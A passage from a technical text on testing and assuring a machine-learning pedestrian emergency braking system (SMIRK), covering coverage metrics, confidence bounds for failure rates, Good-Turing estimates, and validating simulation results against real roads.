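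They analysed 63,517 trips by 1,875 Hyundai cars in the United States, covering just over 1 million kilometres. Their algorithm cuts each trip at the high and low points in the car's speed, ignoring changes of less than 5 m/s, and labels each piece, for example as braking to a stop and then accelerating. It identifies another car cutting in when the gap ahead shrinks by more than the difference in speed can explain. For example, if the gap drops from 60 to 20 metres in one second while the cars are closing at only 5 m/s, a different vehicle must now be in front.

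Such data can give realistic ranges for how fast drivers approach a stop and how late and how hard they brake. They are much less useful for pedestrian behaviour, because the cars recorded only one sample per second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres, and the recordings do not include the reason for each change of speed. A team testing SMIRK could base the car's behaviour on these data, but would need camera recordings or crash investigations for the pedestrian's behaviour.

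Software can rebuild a street as a three-dimensional scene from camera or lidar recordings. Engineers can then move the viewpoint, change the car's speed or insert a pedestrian. These scenes give the detector a far more varied background than SMIRK's green fields. The method works best close to the original route, because the recordings contain no information about surfaces hidden from the sensors.

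Generative models can produce new images or video from a description, and language models can turn a written crash report into a scenario program. Both can reduce the work of writing functional scenarios, which the other methods leave to people, but their output needs more checking. A generated video does not come with ground truth, so someone has to establish where the pedestrian is before counting a miss, and the pedestrian may not move or cast a shadow like a real one. A scenario program is easier to check because an engineer can read it and the simulator enforces the physics built into the simulator. For a safety case, it therefore makes sense to use a language model to propose scenarios and a conventional simulator to run them.

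### Are the failures realistic?

Critics often object that failure search finds crashes that would never happen, and the emergency braking study partly supports this objection. Its search allowed speeds up to 90 km/h, and one of the dangerous regions it found covers curves with a radius of 15 to 40 metres and car speeds above about 36 km/h. A car travelling at speed v on a curve of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v² ÷ r. If its tyres can provide 7 m/s², it can take the 15-metre curve at no more than 37 km/h and the 40-metre curve at no more than 60 km/h. Much of the region therefore combines curves and speeds that a real car could not manage.

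Three senior engineers reviewed the regions and found them consistent with their intuition, so expert review may not catch such cases. A limit on v² ÷ r, set before the search begins, would catch them. Singh and colleagues recommend similar limits for simulated perception errors. For example, an error should not place another vehicle in the sky, because the car could easily detect and reject such an error. Recorded driving data can narrow the ranges further, but ranges that are too narrow exclude the rare events the search is meant to find.

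Singh and colleagues also use a reference driver. They keep a scenario only if a standard mathematical driver model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, would get through it safely. A reasonable driver could therefore have avoided any crash that remains, which makes the crash hard to dismiss. However, the result depends on the model, and one designed for following other cars may not accurately represent how drivers respond to pedestrians.

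Unavoidable crashes can be worth keeping in the tests for other reasons. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues suggest using them to decide when the car should warn its driver to slow down, such as on curves in residential areas. These crashes can also expose faults. A filter that kept only avoidable collisions would have removed TC-OS-5 from SMIRK's tests, along with the evidence that the car hit the runner 10 m/s faster than it should have.

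Even realistic failures do not by themselves give a crash rate. In the search with decision trees, about 70% of the distinct scenarios were failures, but only because the algorithm was designed to find them. The search does not measure how often the conditions for these failures occur on the road.

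## Measuring coverage and deciding when testing is enough

A team can always run more tests, so it needs a criterion for stopping. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or situations that the tests have exercised. A confidence bound gives an upper limit on how often the system could be failing, given the results so far. The team needs both, because full coverage of a poorly chosen set proves little, and a thousand random runs may never include a person standing in the road.

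### Neurons activated

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have executed. This does not work for a neural network, because almost any image runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore counts neurons, the network's basic computing units:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, can depend more on the threshold than on the tests. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four have outputs above 0 and one has an output above 0.75, so coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

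In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave room for better tests. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of them.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage helps find faults. They started with two standard algorithms for adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predict a car's steering angle from camera images. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative correlation. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural images. They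 warn against generating tests to increase neuron coverage, but do not call the measure useless.

Adversarial images are a questionable substitute for failures on the road, but the evidence for coverage is no better with ordinary images. Aghababaeyan (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of natural images a network misclassifies. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) bases the finding in its title on 100 networks and 25 metrics. In an experiment reported in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), retraining on coverage-driven tests did not improve the networks' quality in step with coverage. Yan and colleagues (2020) are more favourable, finding that measures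 based on a network's structure can complement other measures.

The weak results are unsurprising because the formula does not account for whether the network's output is correct. A neuron can be active even when the network misses a pedestrian, so a safety case should not rely on this measure.

### Combinations and tags

A list of operating conditions is a better basis for coverage because an assessor can read it and object to it. Pairwise coverage is

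pairs of classes that occur together in at least one test ÷ all pairs of classes from different factors

Suppose a team varies three factors with two classes each.

| Test | Time | Distance | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Near | Pale |
| 2 | Day | Far | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Near | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Far | Pale |

These four tests cover all 12 pairs, but only four of the eight combinations of three. A detector that fails only for distant people in dark clothes at night would pass every test.

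De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measure how well a collection of recorded scenarios covers an ODD. They sort the scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", and attach tags for relevant attributes, such as "truck". Their tag-based coverage is

Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, n is the number the team wants of each, and the sum runs over all tags and categories. Suppose a team wants ten of each and has two categories, crossing the road and walking along it, and two tags, rain and dusk. If the four counts are 25, 10, 4 and 0, coverage is (10 + 10 + 4 + 0) ÷ 40 = 60%. The 15 surplus recordings of one combination do not make up for the missing ones.

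They tried this on drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways, with 18 tags in 10 categories. Coverage was 100% for n = 10, since the rarest combination occurred 12 times, but it was lower for n = 100. All 18 tags concern the surrounding vehicles, so a collection with no rainy days could also score 100%. The team would notice the gap only if there were a tag for rain.

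### Situations and recorded traffic

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae at the University of York proposed situation coverage in 2015. Engineers define a finite list of situations and divide the number they have tested by the number on the list. For example, combining four types of junction with five types of road user gives 20 situations, and testing 13 of them gives 65% coverage. De Gelder and colleagues explain that a coverage measure has to give a percentage, and that 100% has to be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven and failures found do not qualify, because nobody knows the total for either.

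A list can also omit events that happen in traffic. De Gelder and colleagues propose three measures for checking a set of scenario categories against recordings. The table gives them in their simplest form, with invented examples.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based | Moments that belong to at least one scenario ÷ all recorded moments | 45 of 60 seconds: 75% |
| Actor-based | Relevant road users in at least one scenario ÷ all relevant road users | 2 of 2 pedestrians: 100% |
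| Actor-over-time | Average share of each relevant road user's time that a scenario covers | One pedestrian for 10 of 10 seconds, the other for 2 of 10: 60% |

In the motorway recordings, the ten categories covered about 75% of all moments. During the rest, the car had no other vehicle around it or none that fitted a category. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would have the same effect, so a team can reach full coverage without learning anything. A low figure is more useful because engineers can use it to find recordings they should look at.

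### Auditing SMIRK's pairwise claim

Borg and colleagues state that their 25 pedestrian scenarios provide complete pairwise coverage. Appearance and direction alone have 30 pairings, so the claim can be right only if the team excluded at least five of them.

The published list of scenarios contains 21 of the 30. Over all six factors, it contains 179 of 216 pairs, assuming the distance "left" in TC-OS-10 is a misprint for "close". Six of the missing pairs cannot be tested, because a person 5 metres to the side who stands still or walks parallel to the road is never on a collision course. The other 31 are possible if a standing person's direction is the way they face. Coverage of the possible pairs is therefore 179 ÷ 210, or 85%. The table shows the 17 gaps that involve a particular figure.

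| Figure | Missing directions | Other missing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in casual clothes | Towards the car, away from it | None |
| Man in business casual | Towards, away | Running |
| Woman in business clothes | Away | Standing still; more than 50 m away |
| Man in business clothes | Towards | Standing still; car at 15 to 20 m/s |
| Boy | Towards | None |
| Construction worker | Towards, away | Standing still; centre of the road; car at 15 to 20 m/s |

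The construction worker has the most coverage gaps and is also the figure the safety cage wrongly rejects most often. Real road workers often stand in the road, but SMIRK's worker always starts beside it and moves.

The 13 scenarios with shapes contain 72 of 102 pairs. The shape never stands still or starts on the road in these scenarios, so the team never tested the most obvious cause of ghost braking, an object lying in the lane.

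The car's initial speed also lies outside the planned class in 13 of the 25 pedestrian scenarios. In TC-OS-6, for instance, the planned speed is 15 to 20 m/s, but the reported speed is 3.73 m/s. The true coverage may therefore be higher or lower than 85%.

Neither Borg and colleagues' description of the tests nor RISE's README mentions any excluded pairs. The executable scenarios in the repository would help a reviewer establish which tests the team meant to run. Whatever the explanation for the gaps, the safety case should either withdraw the word "complete" or list every excluded pair with a reason. The gaps do not show that SMIRK is unsafe. Simulating at least 30 pedestrian scenarios instead of 25 would take little extra effort.

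### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of all encounters, and a team tests n encounters that it has drawn at random and independently. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still give the team a 5% chance of such luck is the 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Random trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
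|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

SMIRK did not brake in any of its 13 scenarios with shapes. If these had been random trials, they would show only that it brakes for fewer than about 21% of such shapes. A system that braked for one shape in five would still have a 5.5% chance of passing all 13. Counting the 13 randomised repeats would lower the bound to 11%, but each repeat changes an earlier scenario by at most 10%, so it adds far less information than a new random scenario would.

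Even the 21% bound does not strictly hold, because a program chose the scenarios to cover pairs, so they are not a random sample of the objects on a road. The bound is still a useful check on expectations, since 13 passes could not establish a low rate of ghost braking even under ideal conditions.

Failures raise the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one failure and about 6.3 with two. SMIRK hit the pedestrian in 2 of 25 scenarios, which would give an exact bound of 23% if the scenarios were a random sample.

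### The same calculation in miles

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how ISO 21448 applies similar reasoning to emergency braking. Engineers use field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system. They require the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of data they need to show that it is. For example, if rear-end collisions happened once every 2 million kilometres, the rule of three would require 6 million kilometres without the hazardous event.

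Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.09 per 100 million miles on American roads. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if its rate equals the American one.

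Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, a little under half of the 275 million. The total has grown since and may have passed 275 million, but that alone would not show that the fleet's death rate is as low as human drivers'. The calculation requires that there be no deaths and assumes that the cars and their software stay the same throughout. It also compares the fleet with all American driving, including on roads that Waymo's cars do not use. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so it takes far fewer miles to compare those rates with human drivers'.

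Scenario testing is supposed to reduce the need for such distances, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that it may not always do so. If much of the danger comes from a large number of very rare triggering conditions, finding enough of them may cost more than any company can pay, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

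The chance of meeting a new type of scenario can be estimated from the types that have turned up only once. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953:

probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about f₁ ÷ n, where n is the number of encounters so far and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a team records 2,000 encounters with pedestrians and 60 types occur exactly once, the chance is about 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. To see why, we can remove one encounter from the records and ask whether it would have been new to the team. It would have been if no other encounter was of the same type, which is true of 60 of the 2,000.

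The estimate depends on how finely the team divides encounters into types. If "pedestrian crossing" is a single type, nothing new turns up after the first day. If a type also specifies the exact clothing, light and distance, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a similar effect with recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Dividing 1,533 recordings by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, so the share of recordings in types with few examples rose. With still finer types, about 95% fell into types with fewer than five examples. For a braking system, a sensible division separates conditions that could change whether the car stops in time, and the team should settle on it before looking at the counts.

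The estimate also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. Suppose a team recorded 10,000 encounters before electric scooters arrived in its city, and 50 types appeared only once, which gives an estimate of 0.5%. If scooter riders then make up 2% of encounters, the true chance of something new is at least four times the estimate, and the team could not have learned this from its old records. A milder version of this problem arises when the recordings come from a few streets or a single season.

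Most new scenarios are harmless, so a team deciding whether to stop testing cares more about new types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next test reveals one. The bound stays valid however often the team checks it. An ordinary 95% bound becomes invalid if the team checks it after every test and stops at the first good result, because each check is another chance to get a good result by luck.

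The method works like a bet against a claim. Take the claim that new types of failure still have a probability of at least u = 1%. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each test multiplies it by

1 + λ × (u − Y)

where λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the test reveals a new type of failure and 0 otherwise. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence against the claim. With λ = 1 and no new failures, the money grows by 1% per test and passes 20 after 302 tests. A new type of failure would wipe out 99% of it. The full method averages over different bet sizes and starting times, so that early discoveries do not ruin the bet for good, and this makes it need somewhat more tests.

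Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents, where it gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking. They have not tried it on driving. The method requires tests that represent real use, although an extension lets the team sample some tasks more often and correct for the uneven sampling.

### A defensible stopping rule

ISO 21448 asks for the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario to be "sufficiently small". According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no thresholds. A team has to write its own rule, and it should do so before it sees any results. For a system like SMIRK, the rule could be to stop when all of the following are true:

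1. The tests cover every possible pair of conditions in the ODD, and every combination of three that engineers have reason to fear, such as distance, clothing and light. The team has listed each excluded combination with a reason.
2. The car passes every known hazardous scenario, and a pass means that it avoids contact wherever braking can do so.
3. The car passes enough random scenarios, drawn according to how often their conditions occur in the ODD, to show that its failure rate is within the risk budget.
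4. The upper bound on new types of failure is below the part of the budget that the team has reserved for unidentified errors.

If the budget allows one failure in 1,000 encounters, the third condition requires 2,995 random scenarios without a failure. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 25 hours to simulate, which is feasible.

If a system fails the test, the team can repair it and try again with new scenarios, but must count the attempts. A system that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the repairs change nothing, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The rule should limit the number of attempts or require more scenarios each time.

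The random scenarios are the weakest part of the rule, since someone has to decide how often each condition occurs. If the team assumes one pedestrian in 1,000 is a road worker but the true share on its roads is one in 50, a system that always misses road workers could pass the tests and still fail in 2% of real encounters with pedestrians. Testing each important group separately would guard against this, but only for groups the team has thought of.

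The rule also cannot show that a system meets a target as low as one death per 100 million miles. Simulating that many encounters might be possible, but a simulator is most likely to lack the rare causes that matter at such rates. For those causes, the team has to rely on the vehicle's design, limits on where it may drive, and what the team learns after release.

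## Showing that simulation results hold on the road

Every SMIRK test ran in one commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and Borg and colleagues have not systematically analysed how their safety case would apply to a real vehicle. They believe the requirements would still hold and expect the data work and the deployment stage to change most. Until someone does that analysis, the simulation results are weak evidence that a real car would stop before hitting a pedestrian.

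### What has to match

The result of a simulated emergency stop depends on how the car moves, what its sensors record, how the objects around it look and behave, and which mistakes the detector makes on the resulting images.

Vehicle motion is the easiest of these to check. Engineers brake hard on a track, log the speed and compare the curve with the simulator's. Small differences can change a test's outcome. SMIRK cleared the pedestrian by 1 metre in a test at 15 m/s and by 3 metres in one at 18.9 m/s. If real brakes took 0.2 seconds longer to respond than the simulated ones, the car would travel another 3 metres in the first test and 3.8 metres in the second, and both could end in a collision.

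Sensors are harder to simulate realistically. Vassilev and colleagues ran their stop-sign tests in the CARLA simulator, and they point out that its cameras give clear images even at speeds where a real camera's images blur, and that its weather effects are greatly simplified. Simulated objects also differ from real ones. Real pedestrians, for example, hesitate, turn round and carry umbrellas.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe three gaps between simulation and reality: the perception gap in sensing, the actuation gap in vehicle motion, and the behaviour gap in the resulting driving. They measured all three with a small model car that kept to a marked lane and avoided obstacles indoors. Some tests were fully simulated and others fully real. In "vehicle-in-the-loop" tests, the real car drove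 while its software received simulated images. In "mixed reality" tests, the software received real camera images with simulated obstacles pasted in.

In hundreds of matched tests, the perception gap changed how the car drove more than the actuation gap did, and mixed reality came closest to reproducing the real car's failures. But a model car on a track 4 metres across puts little strain on its tyres or brakes, so the ranking may not hold for an emergency stop from 70 km/h on a wet road. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier comparison of virtual and physical testing, used the same open-source car design, partly because it is affordable and comes with a matching simulator.

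### Comparing the detector's mistakes

Whether a simulated image looks real to a person matters less than whether the detector fails on it when it would fail on the real scene. A team can check this with pairs:

1. Record real approaches to pedestrians with the car's own camera, and measure the positions, the light and the state of the road.
2. Rebuild each approach in the simulator with the same positions, clothing, sun height and camera settings.
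3. Run the same detector, with the same confidence threshold, on both versions.
4. Score each approach as a whole. It counts as a miss if the detector has not found the person by the point where braking must begin.
5. Count how often the two versions agree.

Scoring whole approaches avoids treating 26 nearly identical images as 26 separate pieces of evidence. The table gives an invented result for 1,000 pairs.

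| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected on the road | 940 | 20 |
| Missed on the road | 30 | 10 |

The miss rates look similar, at 4% on the road and 3% in simulation, but the simulator reproduced only 10 of the 40 real misses, or 25%. An engineer using it to find which pedestrians the detector misses would overlook most of them. The team should therefore report the share of real misses that the simulator reproduces, alongside the difference between the two rates.

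Engineers can use that difference to correct later simulation results. Here it is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 2.4 points. If a much larger simulation then gives a miss rate of 3%, adding the upper limit of that interval gives a cautious claim of 5.4% for the road.

The correction also limits how much a simulator can prove. Even if the simulator reproduced every real miss, by the rule of three the team would still need about 3,000 real approaches to support a claim of one miss in 1,000 encounters. Testing the detector on real approaches alone would take roughly as many. The simulator's advantage is that it can vary the speed, the distance and the pedestrian's movements in ways that would be dangerous or slow to stage.

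*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a simpler check. The researchers configured a simulator to produce images resembling a real driving dataset, then compared a steering network's errors on the two sets of images. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues concluded in a follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), that simulated data could replace real data in their application. However, their real data contained only sunny weather, so the comparison does not support using the simulator's images of rain and snow.

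Vassilev and colleagues compared CARLA with the road less directly. They drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, none of their five detectors detected the sign until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance, and average confidence reached 0.75 only about 13 metres from the sign. At 10 mph, confidence passed 0.75 at 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres.

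Their simulations produced similar patterns. When an ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the detectors again found it too late, and on a rainy night confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and rose again. The researchers say this confirms that the simulated findings reflect real conditions, but they call the agreement qualitative. Two drives, at different speeds and with a different obstruction, can show that late detection and sudden drops in confidence happen on real roads, but not that CARLA predicts when they will happen.

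### Streets rebuilt from recordings

Neural rendering narrows the visual gap by building the simulated scene from real camera images. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian splatting to rebuild a 450-metre residential street in Munich. This technique represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs fitted to recorded images. They then had a network steer along the street at 20 km/h in the real car, in plain CARLA, and in CARLA with images rendered by Gaussian splatting.

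| | Real car | Rendered images | Plain CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the street completed | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |
| Recorded positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | Not given |

Engineers testing in plain CARLA would have rejected a network that managed the real street. Rendering corrected that error, and over 3,144 paired images it cut a standard measure of the distance between real and generated images from 245.9 to 37.7. But the car still spent two-thirds of its simulated route outside the corridor. When outside, it was off by about half a metre on average, which can decide whether it touches a parked vehicle or a person beside it.

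The real car never failed, so the experiment cannot show whether rendering reproduces real failures. With only three successes, the real failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Cam2Sim does not yet reconstruct moving objects, so it cannot be used to test a pedestrian braking system on a recorded pedestrian.

*NeuralSRender* (2026) measures the gap between simulated and real images by training models on the first and testing them on the second. A detector trained on plain CARLA images scored 16.7 on real photographs in average precision, which summarises precision and recall on a scale to 100. Training on the same images after a neural network had redrawn them more realistically gave a score of 19.4. Images redrawn with only depth as a guide lowered the detection score to 14.7 but raised the score on a different task, labelling every pixel, from 32.4 to 37.4. A team that has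 validated a renderer for one perception task should therefore validate it again for the next.

Besides image quality, *DecoupleGS* (2026) compares the paths that driving models plan and the shortest time to collision, which are closer to the driving decision. Its 25 recorded sequences include dusk and night. For emergency braking, the most useful equivalent would be the distance at which the car first commands the brakes.

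### One test, two simulators

A team can find out how far its results depend on the simulator before it has any road data. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, the pedestrian warning system on which SMIRK's design is based, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used the same software and the same simple scene in both, with a pedestrian crossing a straight road from the right.

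The researchers used an automated search to produce 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, then ran each set in the other simulator. They called a scenario unsafe if PeVi failed to detect a pedestrian who came within 1 metre or half a second of the car.

| Found in | Verdict there | Scenarios | Same verdict in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Unsafe | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | Safe | 171 | 133 (78%) |
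| Pro-SiVIC | Unsafe | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Safe | 164 | 164 (100%) |

Much of the disagreement between PreScan and Pro-SiVIC came from how the simulators move cars and people. Of the 151 scenarios that were unsafe only in PreScan, 106 were safe in Pro-SiVIC because the car and the pedestrian did not come close to each other. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC.

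Engineers would also have drawn different conclusions from the two sets. In PreScan, most failures occurred above 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only conclusion common to both was that PeVi fails when the car travels at 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing measures that depend less on a simulator's inner workings. The software dates from 2018 and 2019, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful for SMIRK, because the published results for its 38 scenarios come only from Pro-SiVIC. But agreement between two simulators would not validate either one, because both could be wrong in the same way.

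### When the same run gives different results

Repeated runs of the same simulated test can also give different results. In the PeVi study, Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds, and the receiving software lost about a fifth of them. The researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, used the most common measurements, and then found no effect from the lost messages. In the Munich experiment, all three runs in plain CARLA failed, but the car left the road in two and crashed in the other.

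Taking the most common result of repeated runs removes noise that exists only on the test bench. It is the wrong rule if the variation could also occur in the car, for example because the software sometimes processes an image late. If a car hits the pedestrian in 30% of identical runs, the most common result of 20 runs will be a pass about 95% of the time. It is better to report the share of runs that fail, and to treat any collision as a failure until someone has traced it to the test equipment.

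The number of repeats depends on the failure rate the team wants to catch. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the team needs 9 runs if the scenario fails 30% of the time and 29 runs if it fails 10% of the time. SMIRK's published results give one outcome per scenario, and its random repeats changed the speeds and distances, so they cannot show whether outcomes vary between identical runs. Running TC-OS-5 again with identical values would be a simple first step towards explaining why the car barely slowed.

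### What single images miss

Ul Haq and colleagues tested three networks that steer a car, both offline on stored images and online in a closed-loop simulation, to measure how much the offline tests miss. The work covered more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

Large errors on stored images always led to serious safety violations in the closed loop. But many violations happened without any large error, because small ones accumulated. A car that points 1 degree off course drifts almost 0.9 metres sideways over 50 metres. The researchers also looked for conditions in which the offline result would reliably predict the online one, which would let a team skip some simulations, but they found none that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

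Real recordings are much stronger evidence for SMIRK's emergency braking than for a steering network. SMIRK's detector has no influence on the car until SMIRK brakes, so a recording of a real approach contains exactly the images that the detector would have received. Engineers can replay the recording, note when SMIRK would have braked, and calculate the stopping distance from there. This advantage disappears if the system brakes gently at first and then re-evaluates, because the later images would depend on its own braking.

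### Two limits of SMIRK's simulated world

SMIRK's developers gave every pedestrian the simulator's standard radar signature for a human body. Borg and colleagues note that anyone can see how realistic a simulated figure looks, but judging its radar signature takes a sensor expert.

In SMIRK's simulator, the boy and the construction worker return the same radar echo. This shortcut matters because the camera software examines only what the radar has found. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance. If a radar can just detect an adult at 100 metres and a child reflects a quarter as much, it can detect the child only within 100 × 0.25^(1/4), or 71 metres. At 70 km/h, SMIRK would then start looking for a standing child 7 metres later than for an adult, losing almost 0.4 of the 2.6 seconds available on a dry road. No SMIRK test could reveal this delay, because the simulated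 echoes are identical.

The simulated scenes were also limited to what someone had scripted. A real country road has gateposts, mailboxes, deer and tree trunks, so SMIRK's low rate of false positives gives almost no indication of how often it would brake unnecessarily there. Leaving objects out of a simulation can also hide missed detections. Esen and Liao report that their parking system's detector, which they trained on simulated images, usually failed to recognise animals because the training data contained none.

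More realistic rendering would not solve either problem, because the radar needs measured signatures for people of different sizes and the camera needs real recordings of ordinary roads without pedestrians.

### The credibility assessment in regulation

Regulators accept virtual tests only with evidence that the simulation is credible. The UN rules of June 2026 have provisions on this, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out an assessment in its Annex III. In outline, a manufacturer has to do the following:

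1. Manage the simulation tools. It records their versions, the origin of the data that go into them, and the competence of the people who use them.
2. State the purpose and the limits. It describes what the simulation is for, which assumptions it makes, and how much of the safety argument depends on it.
3. Verify the calculations. It looks for programming faults, estimates numerical errors and works out which inputs affect the results most. If a simulator updated positions ten times a second, for example, a car at 15 m/s would move 1.5 metres per step, so a reported margin of 1 metre would mean little.
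4. Validate against physical tests. It chooses measures, sets the accuracy it needs, and compares simulated with real results for the parts and for the whole system.
5. Characterise the uncertainty that remains in the inputs, the models and the results.
6. Document all this for the approval authority, which can examine it and ask for further tests.

These steps leave the hardest decisions open. The regulation does not specify how close the simulated and real results must be, or how many physical tests are enough. It also cannot settle how much the conditions simulated with a validated model may differ from those of the physical tests. A manufacturer that has compared simulated and real stopping distances at 50 km/h on dry asphalt has to argue that its model is also accurate at 70 km/h on a wet road, and an assessor has to decide whether to accept that argument.

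The regulation also has no special provisions for trained networks. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues from the French research project PRISSMA, lists the regulation's twelve groups of performance requirements and finds that none refers to an AI component. A manufacturer could validate its brake model thoroughly and its camera model by image quality alone, without comparing the detector's misses in simulation with those on the road, so an assessor should ask explicitly for that comparison.

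An impression of realism cannot replace evidence that simulation results hold on the road. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge simulated drives, partly in virtual reality. Their judgements of safety and realism varied with the complexity of the test and with whether they could control the car's speed, and those of realism also varied with age. The study also shows a weakness in automatic verdicts, because a simulated car that ignored a red light passed under a common criterion that checks only whether the car stays in its lane.

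### Dividing the tests

A sensible approach is to answer each question in the setting whose errors affect the answer least. For a system like SMIRK, the questions could be divided as follows:

| Question | Main setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly and how hard do the brakes act, wet and dry? | Track | Engineers can measure it directly and put the result into the simulator |
| Does the detector find real people in time? | Recordings from track and road | The images come from the car's own camera |
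| Which combinations of speed, distance and movement end in a collision? | Simulation | Thousands of runs put nobody at risk |
| Does the complete car stop? | Track, with dummies | Real radar, camera and brakes work together |
| How often would the car brake for nothing? | Public roads, with the brake command disconnected | The car meets objects that nobody scripted |

Mixed reality testing is a step between simulation and track testing. A real car can brake on a real surface for a simulated child who runs out from behind a simulated van. This scenario would be hard to stage safely with a real person and slow to repeat with a dummy.

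The team should take the track measurements first, because they are used to tune the simulator. It should hold some back to validate the tuned simulator, just as it keeps verification images out of training. After the simulations, it should repeat a sample of scenarios on the track, including ones that the car passed. Repeating only the failures would reveal the simulator's false alarms, but not the real collisions it missed. In the PeVi study, 22% of the scenarios that were safe in one simulator, PreScan, were unsafe in another, Pro-SiVIC. If the team repeats 59 randomly chosen passes on the track and the car passes them all, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its simulated passes would fail there.

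Road driving takes the longest. To show with the same confidence that a car brakes falsely less than once in 10,000 hours, a team needs about 30,000 hours of driving without a false brake command, or 300 hours from each of 100 cars. The cars can collect these hours during ordinary driving, but their routes have to resemble those in the operational design domain.

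## Repeating the assurance after changes and in service

A team that drives 30,000 hours to test one version of its detector will probably have trained another version before it finishes. Testing reveals missing requirements, such as a rule in SMIRK for people who stand beside the road, and new kinds of road user appear in traffic. The usual fix is to retrain the network. Retraining can change all of the about 7.5 million parameters in SMIRK's detector, so its output can change for any image, including ones it used to get right. Engineers can often show that a fix to ordinary software affects only one function, but they have to test a retrained network in full to find out what changed.

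### The SOTIF loop

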